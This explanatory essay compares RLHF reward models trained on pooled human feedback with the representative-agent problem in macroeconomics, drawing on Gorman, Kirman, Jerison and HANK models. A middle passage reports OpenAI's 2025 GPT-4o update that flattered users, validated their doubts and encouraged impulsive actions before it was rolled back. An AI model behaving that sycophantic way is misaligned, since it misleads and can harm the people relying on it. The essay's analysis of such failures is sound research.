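# When averaged human feedback mispredicts the effects of AI on a population

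## What a reward model averages, and what the average is asked to predict

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers collect judgements from many people, fit one scoring model to all of them, and then train the system to earn high scores. The people disagree on many questions, and the scoring model usually has no record of who gave which judgement. Developers then release the system to a far larger population, expecting that a better score means a better result.

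For decades, macroeconomists made a similar simplification by describing a whole country's spending and saving as the choices of one imagined household. They gradually learned which questions they could answer correctly this way and which depend on how real households differ. Their experience helps with the question of when an AI model that does well on pooled feedback (merged judgements from many people) will also do well across a population.

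Companies now shape their models in several other ways, but they still use human comparisons. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, and also mentions training toward a written constitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for post-training, the phase after a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

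### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the standard process into three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Such answers are expensive, and qualities like tone or tact rarely have one correct version to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the second stage relies on comparisons.

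An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator chose the second response. Most people would probably make the same choice, but there is no such agreement on questions about abortion or how strict a parent should be. Developers put both kinds of judgement into the same dataset and train a reward model on it. The reward model is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score.

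The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices. For responses A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and an annotator has a 73% chance of choosing A. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same 73%. The probability depends only on the gap, so a score means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If annotators chose A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the fitted gap is about 1.

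Quite different groups of people can produce that 73%. Every annotator might lean mildly toward A and pick it 73 times in 100, or 73% of annotators might always pick A and 27% always pick B. The merged data and the fitted score look the same in both cases. The usual reading is the first one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common abstraction as a fixed probability that one response is preferable to another, with disagreement between raters as noise around it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) objects that when the data come from diverse people, fitting one reward function amounts to combining their preferences by a rule that nobody chose openly.

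In the third stage, reinforcement learning changes the language model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it gives each possible response. The aim is to maximise

$$\text{average score} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{divergence from the starting model}$$

The second term is a penalty for straying, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Liu and colleagues explain that developers want this penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and without a restraint the language model may drift toward responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

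The penalty also determines how much a small difference in score matters. In the idealised case where training reaches the exact optimum, it multiplies the odds of giving A over B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$. Take a starting model that gives A and B equally often, with a score gap of 1. With λ at 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, which matches the split among the annotators. With λ at 0.2, it gives A more than 99% of the time, so the answer preferred by 27 people in 100 almost never appears. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy at this step. The sizes of the score gaps therefore matter, as well as the order of the scores. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that two utility functions which rank every output alike lead to the same policies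 without a penalty, but generally not with one.

Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly. They still assume a single set of preferences behind the data.

### One user standing in for many

A representative agent is a single imagined decision-maker whose choices stand for the combined choices of a population. A heterogeneous-agent model instead represents people who differ from one another and derives the aggregate from their distribution.

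Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) write in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF, by fitting one reward model to the comparisons of a mixed population, effectively constructs a utility function for a "mythical" representative user, the one whose tastes would best explain all the recorded choices. They then ask whether a model that suits this user also suits real users on average. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues start from the same observation in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), writing that RLHF is "designed as if there were a single representative user".

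Both papers study average utility, and Gölz and colleagues take their tools from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Extending the comparison to macroeconomics goes a step further and has limits. A household in an economic model has a budget and responds to prices, whereas the mythical user only has scores for outputs. Economists also use a representative household to describe an economy, while AI developers train a product to please the mythical user, so any error in how that user represents real people carries over into the product. The mathematics of averaging is common to both, including the question of when a representative agent exists.

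### Four quantities

Much confusion about pooled feedback comes from mixing up four quantities that sound alike. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A developer must choose between two versions of a writing assistant that will help 1,000 applicants with essays for 100 university places. Version A writes smooth, conventional essays, while version B keeps more of the applicant's own voice.

The reward model outputs a *pooled reward score*. If annotators prefer A's essays to B's in 73 of 100 comparisons, A scores about 1 higher than B.

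*Average utility* is the mean, over all users, of how much each one values an output, strength of preference included. Gölz and colleagues put each user's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and define

$$\text{AvgUtil}(x) = \text{the mean of } u(x) \text{ over the population}$$

where $u(x)$ is one user's utility for output $x$. Suppose 73% of the applicants value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 27% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. Average utility is then about 0.47 for A and 0.61 for B. If the annotators have the same tastes and always pick their favourite, the score favours A and average utility favours B, because a comparison records which essay someone likes better and leaves out by how much. Real choices are less clear-cut. Gölz and colleagues assume that people choose less consistently between options they value about equally, which lets some information about strength into the data.

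The *average effect on one user taken alone* is the change in an applicant's prospects when that applicant gets the assistant and everyone else carries on as before, averaged over applicants. Suppose that A raises a lone user's chance of a place from 10% to 15%. These effects can differ greatly from person to person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) looks for the source of RLHF's losses at the level of individual participants or groups, whereas Gölz and colleagues measure the loss for the population as a whole.

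The *aggregate outcome* is a property of the whole population after deployment, such as total harm, the diversity of content or how widely opinions vary. When all 1,000 applicants use A, there are still only 100 places, so the average chance of admission is back at 10%. An applicant who uses A alone does gain, but these gains cannot be summed across applicants, and the university now has a thousand similar essays to read. Averaging individual applicants' answers would not have revealed either effect, however accurate the survey.

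### What a score predicts

A reward model explicitly predicts only which of two responses an annotator will choose. Developers can check that prediction against comparisons they held back from training. A developer who chooses between two models by their reward scores is also implicitly predicting that deployment will go better with the higher-scoring one, although nobody publishes a reward score as a forecast of what will happen to a population.

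OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a decision of this kind. Before releasing an update to ChatGPT, the company ran tests on fixed datasets, which it treated as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". It also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users received the new version, and judged them on aggregate measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o passed both kinds of test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this concern against the positive signals from users and launched the update. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28.

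The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. The people who tried the model in A/B tests may well have liked it, but it was a mistake to infer from this that the deployment would go well. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It added that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, one default personality cannot suit every preference.

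This is one incident, reported by the developer itself. Part of the failure is also unrelated to averaging, since a single user can reward flattery too. The case is good evidence that companies do rely on aggregate approval when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it provides little evidence of how often that reasoning fails.

### The inference as an argument

Written out in full, the reasoning needs four premises.

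1. Pooled comparisons recover average utility.
2. Effects are even enough across users for the mean to determine the total.
3. Users do not affect one another.
4. Deployment leaves preferences and the user population unchanged.

The conclusion is that the higher-scoring model gives the better aggregate outcome. Later sections describe what economists learned about the same problem, then test the premises in this order. The conclusion can still be true if a premise fails, because choosing between two models requires only ranking them correctly, and an error may be too small to reverse the ranking. But we could no longer infer the outcome from the score. The argument also assumes that people are better off with outputs they value, as economists commonly assume about what consumers buy. Flattery is a counterexample, but it would be one even in a population of one person, so averaging isn't the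 cause.

The first premise, which is the most technical, requires annotators to resemble users and their choices to reveal how strongly they prefer one response to another. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish the people a system will affect from the much smaller group that developers can ask, whom they have often recruited through crowd-work platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model must generalise to unrated responses, new prompts and people who gave no feedback. Theorists agree that comparisons can mislead about the strength of preferences, but they differ on how badly. Gölz and colleagues find potentially severe losses of average utility, while Oko and colleagues find mostly moderate ones.

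Using average utility as the target is a choice, which *The Sign Estimator* defends with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society all choose consistently among gambles, and society follows any unanimous preference, then society must rank its options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The paper concedes that its own utilities are for definite outcomes, not gambles. Weighting everyone equally, as an average does, also requires a further assumption.

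The second premise is trivially true only when the average is of the effect itself, because the total effect is then that average multiplied by the number of people. Developers more often know the average of something else, such as ratings or hours of use, and harm may not rise in proportion to it. Suppose 1,000 users average one hour a day with a chatbot, and harm begins above four hours. If everyone spends one hour, nobody is harmed. If 100 people spend ten hours each and the rest spend none, the average is still one hour, but 100 people are harmed.

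Statisticians call the third premise "no interference". We need it to infer the effects of a full release from a small trial, because the people in an A/B test live among others who still have the old version. The test therefore measures the new model's effect in a world that has barely changed. In the admissions example, the premise fails because applicants compete for a fixed number of places. It can also fail when people imitate or talk to one another.

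The fourth premise concerns time. Annotators' choices record what people wanted from a model before its release, when they had not yet lived with it. Afterwards they may want different things, and some may leave while others arrive. The data for the next model then reflect the effects of the last one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may use people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, to train its models, including GPT-6 Astra, subject to users' privacy settings. The summary does not specify whether those interactions are used as preference judgements. If they are, a deployed model helps produce the feedback that shapes its successor.

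## When a population can be treated as one person

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized forecasters for assuming that past patterns, such as how household spending moved with income, would continue under a new policy, such as a tax. He argued that people change their plans when the rules change, so the old patterns may break down. This argument, the Lucas critique, persuaded economists to build their models from things that a policy should not change, such as tastes and technology, an approach they call giving a model microfoundations. The easiest way to do this was to write down the tastes of one household and let it stand for everyone. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, observe that this became standard practice after Lucas's paper, although the idea of a representative agent goes back to the 1880s.

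Treating a population as one household is safe only if a single household could make the same choices as all the real households combined. Economists know fairly precisely when such a household exists.

### Gorman's condition

In 1953 William Gorman asked when total demand depends only on prices and total income, regardless of who has the income. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) state his answer in terms of Engel curves, which show how a person's purchases of a good vary with income while prices stay fixed. Total demand has this property if and only if everyone's Engel curves are straight lines with a common slope. Person $i$, with income $y_i$, then spends on a given good

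$$x_i = a_i + b\,y_i$$

The constant $a_i$ can differ from person to person, but the slope $b$ must be the same for everyone. It is the marginal propensity to consume the good, meaning the share of a small extra sum of income that a person spends on it. Adding up over the population gives

$$\sum x_i = \sum a_i + b \sum y_i$$

Individual incomes now matter only through their sum.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have an income of 100. Ana spends 20 plus 30% of her income on food, and Ben spends 5 plus 30% of his, so Ana spends 50, Ben spends 35, and the total is 85. If 50 of income moves from Ben to Ana, she spends 15 more on food and he spends 15 less, so the total is still 85.

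If Ana instead spends half her income on food and Ben a tenth, they spend 50 and 10 when each has 100, a total of 60. After the same transfer of 50 from Ben to Ana, they spend 75 and 5, a total of 80. Their combined income is 200 in both cases, so their total spending on food can't be calculated from combined income alone. The change in the total equals the amount transferred times the difference between the shares of extra income they spend on food, here 50 × 0.4 = 20. Jamilov (2023), in *Heterogeneous Agents in Macroeconomics*, derives the same result for any number of people: redistribution leaves demand unchanged only if all marginal propensities to consume are equal.

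Few populations come close to meeting Gorman's condition. According to Jackson and Yariv, it essentially requires that people either spend all extra income on the same one good or have identical homothetic preferences, which means that each person divides a large budget among goods in the same proportions as a small one. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, think it fair to say that Gorman's representative "almost never exists". Economists still teach his condition as the test of when a population can be treated as one person, for instance in a lecture by Humphrey Yang and Thomas Sargent announced in QuantEcon's *New Lecture* (2025).

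Sandomirskiy and Ushchev also describe a much looser standard, which lets the representative's preferences depend on how income is distributed. If everyone has homothetic preferences, identical or not, a representative of this kind always exists. With 100 each, Ana and Ben together behave like one consumer who spends 30% of income on food, even if both their incomes double. After the transfer, they behave like one who spends 40%. So a representative that works while everyone's share of income stays the same may be useless for studying a policy that changes the shares.

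### What survives addition

Gorman's problem takes incomes as given, but in a market economy incomes depend on prices, because people earn by selling what they own, including their labour. Around 1973 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu studied this harder case. They worked with excess demand, the amount of each good that a person wants minus the amount they already own.

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, lists the three properties of individual excess demand that still hold when we add up everyone's demand. Total excess demand is continuous, so a tiny change in prices doesn't make it jump. It obeys Walras' law, meaning that at any prices, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. And it depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price doesn't change it.

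No other property is certain to survive aggregation. Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, some population of ordinary consumers will produce it, as long as we leave out prices very close to zero. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a basic test of consistency, someone who chose x when y was affordable should not choose y on another occasion when x is affordable. Every member of a population can pass this test while their combined purchases fail it. Without some restriction of this kind, economists cannot show that a market has a single equilibrium and returns to it after a disturbance, and they cannot say what a change of policy will do.

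Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that the theorem holds even when everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. In *Foundations of Neoclassical Growth*, Acemoglu (2012) calls the theorem a severe warning against assuming a representative household. He adds that it comes partly from very strong income effects, the changes in demand that follow when a price change makes some people richer and others poorer. Approximately realistic preferences, together with limits on how income is distributed, rule out the most extreme cases. Firms have no income effects of this kind, and a representative firm exists under standard assumptions.

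People who use a chatbot don't trade goods at market prices, so we can learn little about them directly from this theorem. Jackson and Yariv's result is closer to the problem of a reward model because it concerns utility itself. They suppose that everyone's utility has the same form, $V(x, a)$, where $x$ is an outcome and $a$ is a personal trait such as aversion to risk. They then ask whether the population's weighted average utility could be $V(x, \bar a)$, the utility of a single person with some trait $\bar a$.

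The answer depends on whether people share an outcome. If each person receives a separate allocation, and the representative evaluates the average allocation, then utility must have the form

$$V(x, a) = c \cdot x + h(a)$$

An extra unit must be worth the same to everybody, however much they already have. If everyone experiences the same outcome, as with a public park, the condition is weaker:

$$V(x, a) = h(a)\,f(x) + g(x)$$

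People's rankings of outcomes can then differ only because they give different weights to one common consideration, $f$. Almost none of the utility functions that economists use satisfy either condition.

Jackson and Yariv's example uses people with constant relative risk aversion, whose caution, relative to the sums at stake, is the same for small and large sums. If two such people have coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8, are weighted equally, and receive the same reward, their average utility has a coefficient of 0.5 at a reward of 1 but only about 0.24 at a reward of 100. The average utility therefore does not have constant relative risk aversion. When everyone shares the outcome, we can still compute it, but we can't assume it has the same simple form as the individual utilities.

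### Kirman's four objections

Kirman used results like these to argue that economists should give up the representative agent altogether. He made four objections.

He began by arguing that there is no plausible formal justification for treating a population as a single maximiser. Assumptions such as identical homothetic preferences would justify treating it this way, but he thought few economists would find them plausible. Without such assumptions, the consistency of individuals neither guarantees the consistency of the group nor follows from it. The mathematics is beyond dispute, but it shows only that collective consistency is not guaranteed, and real populations may be more consistent than the worst case. For a reward model, the corresponding problem is a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with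 Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if there is no such cycle.

Kirman's next objection is that a representative who matches the population today may no longer match it after a policy change. An economist typically changes a tax in the model, works out the representative's new choice, and treats it as the forecast. But many policies affect people differently, often on purpose. In the second example above, an economist who had fitted a representative to Ana and Ben before the transfer would predict food spending of 60 afterwards, but the actual figure is 80. Kirman cites a study of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. These requirements change the behaviour of only some investors, so economists need a different representative once the rule is in force, and studying the old one gives misleading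 conclusions.

The Lucas critique also applies to the models it inspired. In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide (2010) simulated an economy of differing households under various tax and spending policies and fitted a representative-agent model to the results. The model's supposedly fixed parameters changed with the policy, which biased its predictions. In a 2009 version of the paper, they found that the fitted model treated aggregation errors as shocks to preferences, so an economist who saw only the totals would have concluded that people's tastes kept changing. A reward model fitted to judgements of today's responses could likewise mispredict how users will react to a new system that affects some of them much more than others.

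Kirman then grants that the representative matches the population both before and after the change. Even then, recommending the situation the representative prefers can be a mistake, because the representative can prefer situation a to situation b when every real person prefers b to a. Michael Jerison found the first numerical example of this in 1984, and Kirman explains it with a diagram of two people and two goods.

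Suppose Ana and Ben have new tastes and equal budgets. In situation a, Ana chooses a bundle $y_A$ and Ben chooses $y_B$, which add up to $y$. In situation b, prices and incomes are different, and they choose $x_A$ and $x_B$, which add up to $x$. Ana prefers $x_A$ to $y_A$ and Ben prefers $x_B$ to $y_B$, so both prefer situation b. Kirman then draws the indifference curves of an imaginary consumer who has their combined budget. (An indifference curve joins bundles that a person likes equally.) This consumer would choose exactly what the pair choose in total, $y$ in situation a and $x$ in situation b. But the curve through $y$ is higher than the curve through $x$, so the imaginary consumer prefers situation a.

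We cannot detect the error from the two choices. Ana and Ben could not have afforded, in either situation, the total they chose in the other, so their combined purchases never reflect a direct choice between $x$ and $y$. To rank the two, we have to work from what people would buy at the prices in between, and adding up those purchases can give the wrong ranking.

Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, gives an example of how large the error can get. The price of one good doubles, and two consumers with equal incomes each need 75% more income to be as well off as before. The representative consumer, whose demand equals their combined demand at all prices and incomes, needs only 12% more. If both incomes rise by 50% when the price doubles, the representative consumer is better off even though both real consumers are worse off.

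To see why, suppose the price rises in small steps, and at each step we give each person the extra cost of what they are buying at that moment. The two consumers need the money at slightly different times. When the price has risen by half, one needs about 39% more income and the other 37.5%. For the representative consumer, we base the compensation on average purchases, which gives one of the two too little at the start. In Jerison's example, a consumer who falls even slightly short buys much less of the good whose price is rising. Average purchases therefore drop, we add less money at the next step, and soon both consumers are short.

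These tastes are odd; for instance, both consumers buy less of the other good as they get richer. In Jerison's original example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income was enough to remove the disagreement. He also proves that the gap must be small if the representative's own preferences are homothetic, as they are in most macroeconomic models. When he looked for bad cases in a standard calculation of what faster economic growth is worth, the error stayed below 3.4%. Kirman's third objection is therefore right in principle but probably minor in much of macroeconomics. However, Jerison's bounds depend on assumptions about consumers and budgets that have no obvious equivalent for AI feedback.

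Economists call a representative "positive" if it reproduces people's choices and "normative" if its preferences are also a sound guide to their welfare. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) discusses one case in which it is both, where a planner distributes income optimally at all prices. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2024), we cannot tell from average demand alone which kind we have, but we can test it with data on how much demand varies around the average. The corresponding failure in RLHF would be a reward model that scores one response above another that every annotator prefers. A later section examines this possibility.

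Kirman's last objection is that anyone who tests a theory of behaviour on a representative agent is also testing the assumption that the population acts like one person. If the test fails, we can't tell whether the theory or that assumption is wrong. For example, economists had found that national consumption was too smooth to fit the theory that people spend according to their expected lifetime income. Kirman points to a model by Richard Clarida in which every individual follows the theory and people differ only in age, yet total consumption is as smooth as in the real data.

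An, Chang and Kim (2009), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy*, later turned this objection into an experiment. They started from a condition that any household should satisfy if it can choose its hours of work freely:

$$\psi h^{\gamma} = w\,c^{-\sigma}$$

The left side is the unpleasantness of a little more work when the household already works $h$ hours. The right side is the value of what the extra wages would buy, given a wage $w$ and consumption $c$. γ should be positive, because each additional hour is normally harder to bear than the last. But when An and colleagues fitted the condition to American data from 1964 to 2003, as if the data came from one household, γ was between about −0.57 and −0.44. This imaginary household finds each hour easier than the one before, so its utility is not concave, and it would often work longer when wages are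 low. Other economists had taken similar estimates as a sign that the theory's assumptions about the labour market are wrong.

An and colleagues then built an artificial economy in which the labour market works perfectly and every household has the same tastes, with γ set at 2.5. The households differ in productivity and wealth. They can borrow only up to a limit, cannot insure against bad luck, and must work either a fixed number of hours or not at all. The researchers used only the economy's totals to estimate the preferences of a single stand-in household. Even with 640 quarters of data, their estimates of γ lay between −0.24 and −0.01. Their test rejected the theory of behaviour 98 times in 100, although every household followed it. The same statistical method came close to 2.5 on an economy with only one household, so the method was not at fault.

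They then removed one restriction at a time. When households could choose any number of hours but still could not insure themselves, the estimates were between 2.6 and 2.8, because everyone's hours and consumption tended to rise and fall together. When households had full insurance but still faced the all-or-nothing choice, the stand-in was well behaved, with γ at about 0.8, though it shifted its hours much more readily than any real household would. The aggregation failed only when both restrictions applied. A household that must work full time or not at all does not satisfy the condition exactly, because it only compares two options, and adding up many such comparisons does not give an equation that one household would obey. Average wealth alone still predicted wages and interest rates almost perfectly, an example of the approximate aggregation that the next section explains.

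This is strong evidence for Kirman's point, though it comes from one artificial economy. Liu and colleagues note that the standard preference model in RLHF also assumes that all annotators choose in the same way. So when a reward model predicts badly, its developers may not know whether their theory of choice is wrong or their annotators differ from one another.

### Why economists kept the representative agent

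Kirman wrote that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial", but he expected it to live on. Its main attraction is that economists can solve models that use it. He quotes Arthur Lewbel, an expert on aggregation, who thought that most uses of a representative consumer were illegitimate but that economists were unlikely to abandon it because it made macroeconomics so much simpler. Kirman compares them to someone who has dropped his keys in the dark and looks for them under a street light. This seems a little harsh, since Jerison notes that national data on demand rarely violate the consistency conditions, and his bounds show that the errors can be small. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) also shows that a representative exists quite generally if the distribution of income can adjust to make it work. Such a representative can help economists describe past purchases, but not predict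 the effects of a redistribution.

The Lucas critique is still a good reason to build models on people's tastes and constraints, but it doesn't require a model to have only one person. A model with a million different households also has microfoundations, though for many years such models were much harder to solve.

Kirman himself thought that differences between people might rescue the standard theory of markets. Suppose each person will buy a machine once its price falls below a personal limit. Total demand jumps if everyone has the same limit, but if the limits are spread out, people start buying at different prices and total demand changes smoothly. In 1983 Werner Hildenbrand proved a stronger result. If each higher income class contains a smaller share of the population, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even if some individuals' demand does not. Jean-Michel Grandmont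 found an example in which widely varying preferences give a market a single, stable equilibrium as long as people stay within their budgets, even if they don't maximise anything.

If the preferences in Grandmont's model are spread out enough, total demand becomes identical to that of one textbook consumer. Kirman still refused to call this consumer representative, because its orderly behaviour comes from the differences between people and it need not resemble any of them.

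## When household differences change the behaviour of an economy

An economy of differing households is hard to model because the households plan ahead. A household needs to forecast wages and interest rates to decide how much to save. Those depend on how much everyone else saves, which depends on how wealth is distributed, so in principle each household has to track the whole distribution. By the 1990s economists had heterogeneous-agent models for studying inequality and tax reform, but they rarely used them to study booms and recessions, when the distribution keeps changing.

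In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, Krusell and Smith (1998) let households forecast from average wealth alone, then compared the forecasts with what happened in the simulated economy. The forecasts were almost perfect. The mean of the wealth distribution was very nearly enough to predict the aggregate, even though the households did not meet Gorman's condition. Economists call this result approximate aggregation.

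### Why average wealth was enough

*Microeconomic Heterogeneity and Macroeconomic Shocks* (Kaplan and Violante, 2018) explains why this works. Interest rates depend on the economy's total capital, and most of it belongs to rich households. These households can absorb bad luck, and each saves roughly the same share of an extra dollar of wealth, so total saving hardly depends on which of them has the dollar. The share saved varies much more among households close to their borrowing limit, but they own so little that their behaviour barely affects the total.

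Suppose 100 households own $10 million in total, and the poorest 40 own $100,000 of it. If every household keeps 95% of its wealth until next year, $9.5 million is left. If the poorest 40 instead spend everything they have and the rest still keep 95%, the total is only 1% lower. An economist forecasting the capital stock can therefore ignore the poorest 40.

Krusell and Smith also found that after a change in productivity, total output, consumption and investment moved almost exactly as they would with one representative household. Many economists concluded that differences between households do not matter for the economy as a whole. Models that included these differences also took far more computing, so economists saw little reason to use them.

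Kaplan and Violante call this reading inaccurate. The original result was about forecasting prices in a model where the main disturbance was to productivity. Krusell and Smith had also built a version in which some households were more patient than others. This made the distribution of wealth more realistic, and total consumption no longer behaved like that of one far-sighted household. Likewise, in the artificial economy of An, Chang and Kim, average wealth predicted prices, but no sensible single household could represent the population.

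Suppose the government sends each of the 100 households $1,000, and the poorest 40 spend half of it while the other 60 spend 2%. Total spending rises by $21,200. The poorest 40 own only 1% of the wealth but account for $20,000, or 94%, of the extra spending, so we can't ignore them when predicting how spending will change, even if we could when predicting total wealth.

The recession after the 2008 financial crisis made the importance of household differences hard to overlook. The collapse in house prices hurt some households far more than others, and how much each one cut its spending depended on its marginal propensity to consume and its access to cash. A model with only one household cannot represent this variation.

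### Who spends an extra dollar

After the crisis, economists began to add differing households to the New Keynesian model, the standard framework at central banks. In this model, firms find it costly to change their prices, so a change in interest rates affects output and employment as well as inflation. Economists call the version with differing households a heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian model, or HANK, and the older version with a single household RANK.

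The two versions differ most in how households respond to extra income. A representative household that lives forever spreads a windfall over its whole future, so it spends only about 0.5% of it per quarter. It also readily postpones spending when interest rates rise. By contrast, Kaplan and Violante cite evidence from stimulus payments, lottery wins and surveys that real households spend a sizeable part of a small windfall soon after getting it, and that those with little cash spend the most. People also cut spending after a loss by more than they raise it after a gain. About a third of American households have almost no money they can easily reach, and these households do not react to interest rates.

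Allowing households to differ is not enough to reproduce these facts. When Kaplan and Violante gave their households a single kind of asset and matched the total wealth in the data, the average propensity was about 4% per quarter. That is eight times the representative household's figure but still far too low, because most households in that model have savings to draw on. So they used two assets, one like a bank account that pays little and one like a house or a pension that pays more but is costly to sell. Many households then put nearly all their wealth into the second kind and live from payday to payday, although they are not poor. Economists call them "wealthy hand-to-mouth", and they make up about two thirds of the American households with little accessible money. With both assets, the average propensity is 15–20%, in line with the evidence.

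### One shock, two models

Kaplan and Violante then compared this HANK model with a RANK model that had the same firms, government, central bank and pair of assets, but no differences between households. They applied one unexpected disturbance at a time to both models and tracked total consumption as it returned to normal.

To find out why consumption changed, they also let households respond to one thing at a time, for instance to the new interest rates while wages, taxes and share prices stayed at their old levels. They call the two models *strongly equivalent* for a given shock if consumption follows the same path in both for the same reasons, *weakly equivalent* if the path is the same but the reasons differ, and *nonequivalent* if the path differs.

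When every household suddenly became more patient, the models were strongly equivalent. Consumption fell along almost identical paths, and in both, nearly all the fall came directly from people's wish to postpone spending.

A drop in productivity produced only weak equivalence. The two paths were again almost identical. In both models, lower productivity raises firms' costs and therefore inflation, and the central bank responds by raising interest rates. In RANK, the higher rates account for the entire fall in consumption. In HANK, they account for less than half, and most of the rest comes from households cutting back because they have less income. An economist who only wants to forecast consumption could use either model. But RANK implies that consumption would not fall if interest rates did not rise, and HANK does not imply this.

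After an unexpected rise in interest rates, consumption fell by roughly 50% more in RANK than in HANK in the first quarter. RANK's representative household reacts strongly to the interest rate itself, which explains its whole response, whereas in HANK falling incomes matter at least as much as the interest rate.

RANK and HANK differed most when the government borrowed money and sent it to households. In RANK, consumption doesn't change, whatever the size of the payment. The representative household knows it will repay the debt through later taxes, so it saves the money, a result known as Ricardian equivalence. In HANK, households spend about 20% of a small payment in the first quarter, before counting the further income that their spending creates. They spend a smaller share of a large payment because it leaves more of them with enough cash, and those households save the rest. A government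 therefore cannot use a RANK model to choose the size of a payment.

### Response and exposure

The effect of a payment also depends on who gets it. Suppose one household spends 50% of any extra income and two others each spend 2%. Their average propensity to spend is 18%, so a representative household with this propensity would spend $54 of a $300 transfer, however the government divided the money. The three households would also spend $54 in total if each got $100, but they would spend $150 if the first got everything and $6 if the other two shared it.

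We can write the difference as a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together. Suppose household $i$ receives $t_i$ and spends a share $m_i$ of it. For $N$ households with average payment $\bar t$ and average propensity $\bar m$, total extra spending is

$$\sum m_i t_i = N\left[\,\bar m\,\bar t + \operatorname{cov}(m,t)\,\right]$$

where $\operatorname{cov}(m,t)$ is the mean of $(m_i - \bar m)(t_i - \bar t)$ over all households. The representative household gives us the first term and leaves out the second.

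| Who receives the $300 | From the averages | From the covariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | $54 | $0 | $54 |
| The 50% spender | $54 | +$96 | $150 |
| The two 2% spenders | $54 | −$48 | $6 |

The averages are enough whenever the covariance is zero. This happens if everyone has the same propensity, as Gorman's condition requires, if everyone receives the same amount, or if people differ in both but the differences are uncorrelated. A very diverse population can therefore behave like its average, as long as the people who respond most are not unusually exposed or sheltered. The formula holds for any effect that is a response multiplied by an exposure, including the uneven effects of AI systems discussed in a later section.

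This calculation counts only the first round of spending, although one person's spending becomes another's income. It also assumes that each household spends a fixed share of any payment, but Kaplan and Violante found that the share falls as payments grow.

Two studies show that the effect of government spending on output can depend on how taxes are divided among households. In both, the government buys more goods and immediately raises taxes to pay for them, while the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant. Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2025), in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, prove that in their model output rises by exactly one dollar for every dollar spent, however much households differ. Taxes are proportional to income, so each household's extra tax cancels out its extra earnings, and nobody has a reason to change their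 consumption. In the model of Debortoli and Galí (2025), from *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations*, every household pays the same amount of tax instead. Hand-to-mouth households earn less than average, so the tax exceeds their gain in wages. They have to cut their consumption, and output rises by less than a dollar for every dollar spent.

### How many types of household are enough

If the problem comes mainly from households that spend all their income, a model may need only two groups, these households and ones that save and borrow freely, instead of a full distribution. Economists have used such models since 1989. *Comment on "Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations"* (Rognlie, 2024) describes them as a simple way to match the high propensities to consume in the data, and as especially natural for questions about taxes and government spending.

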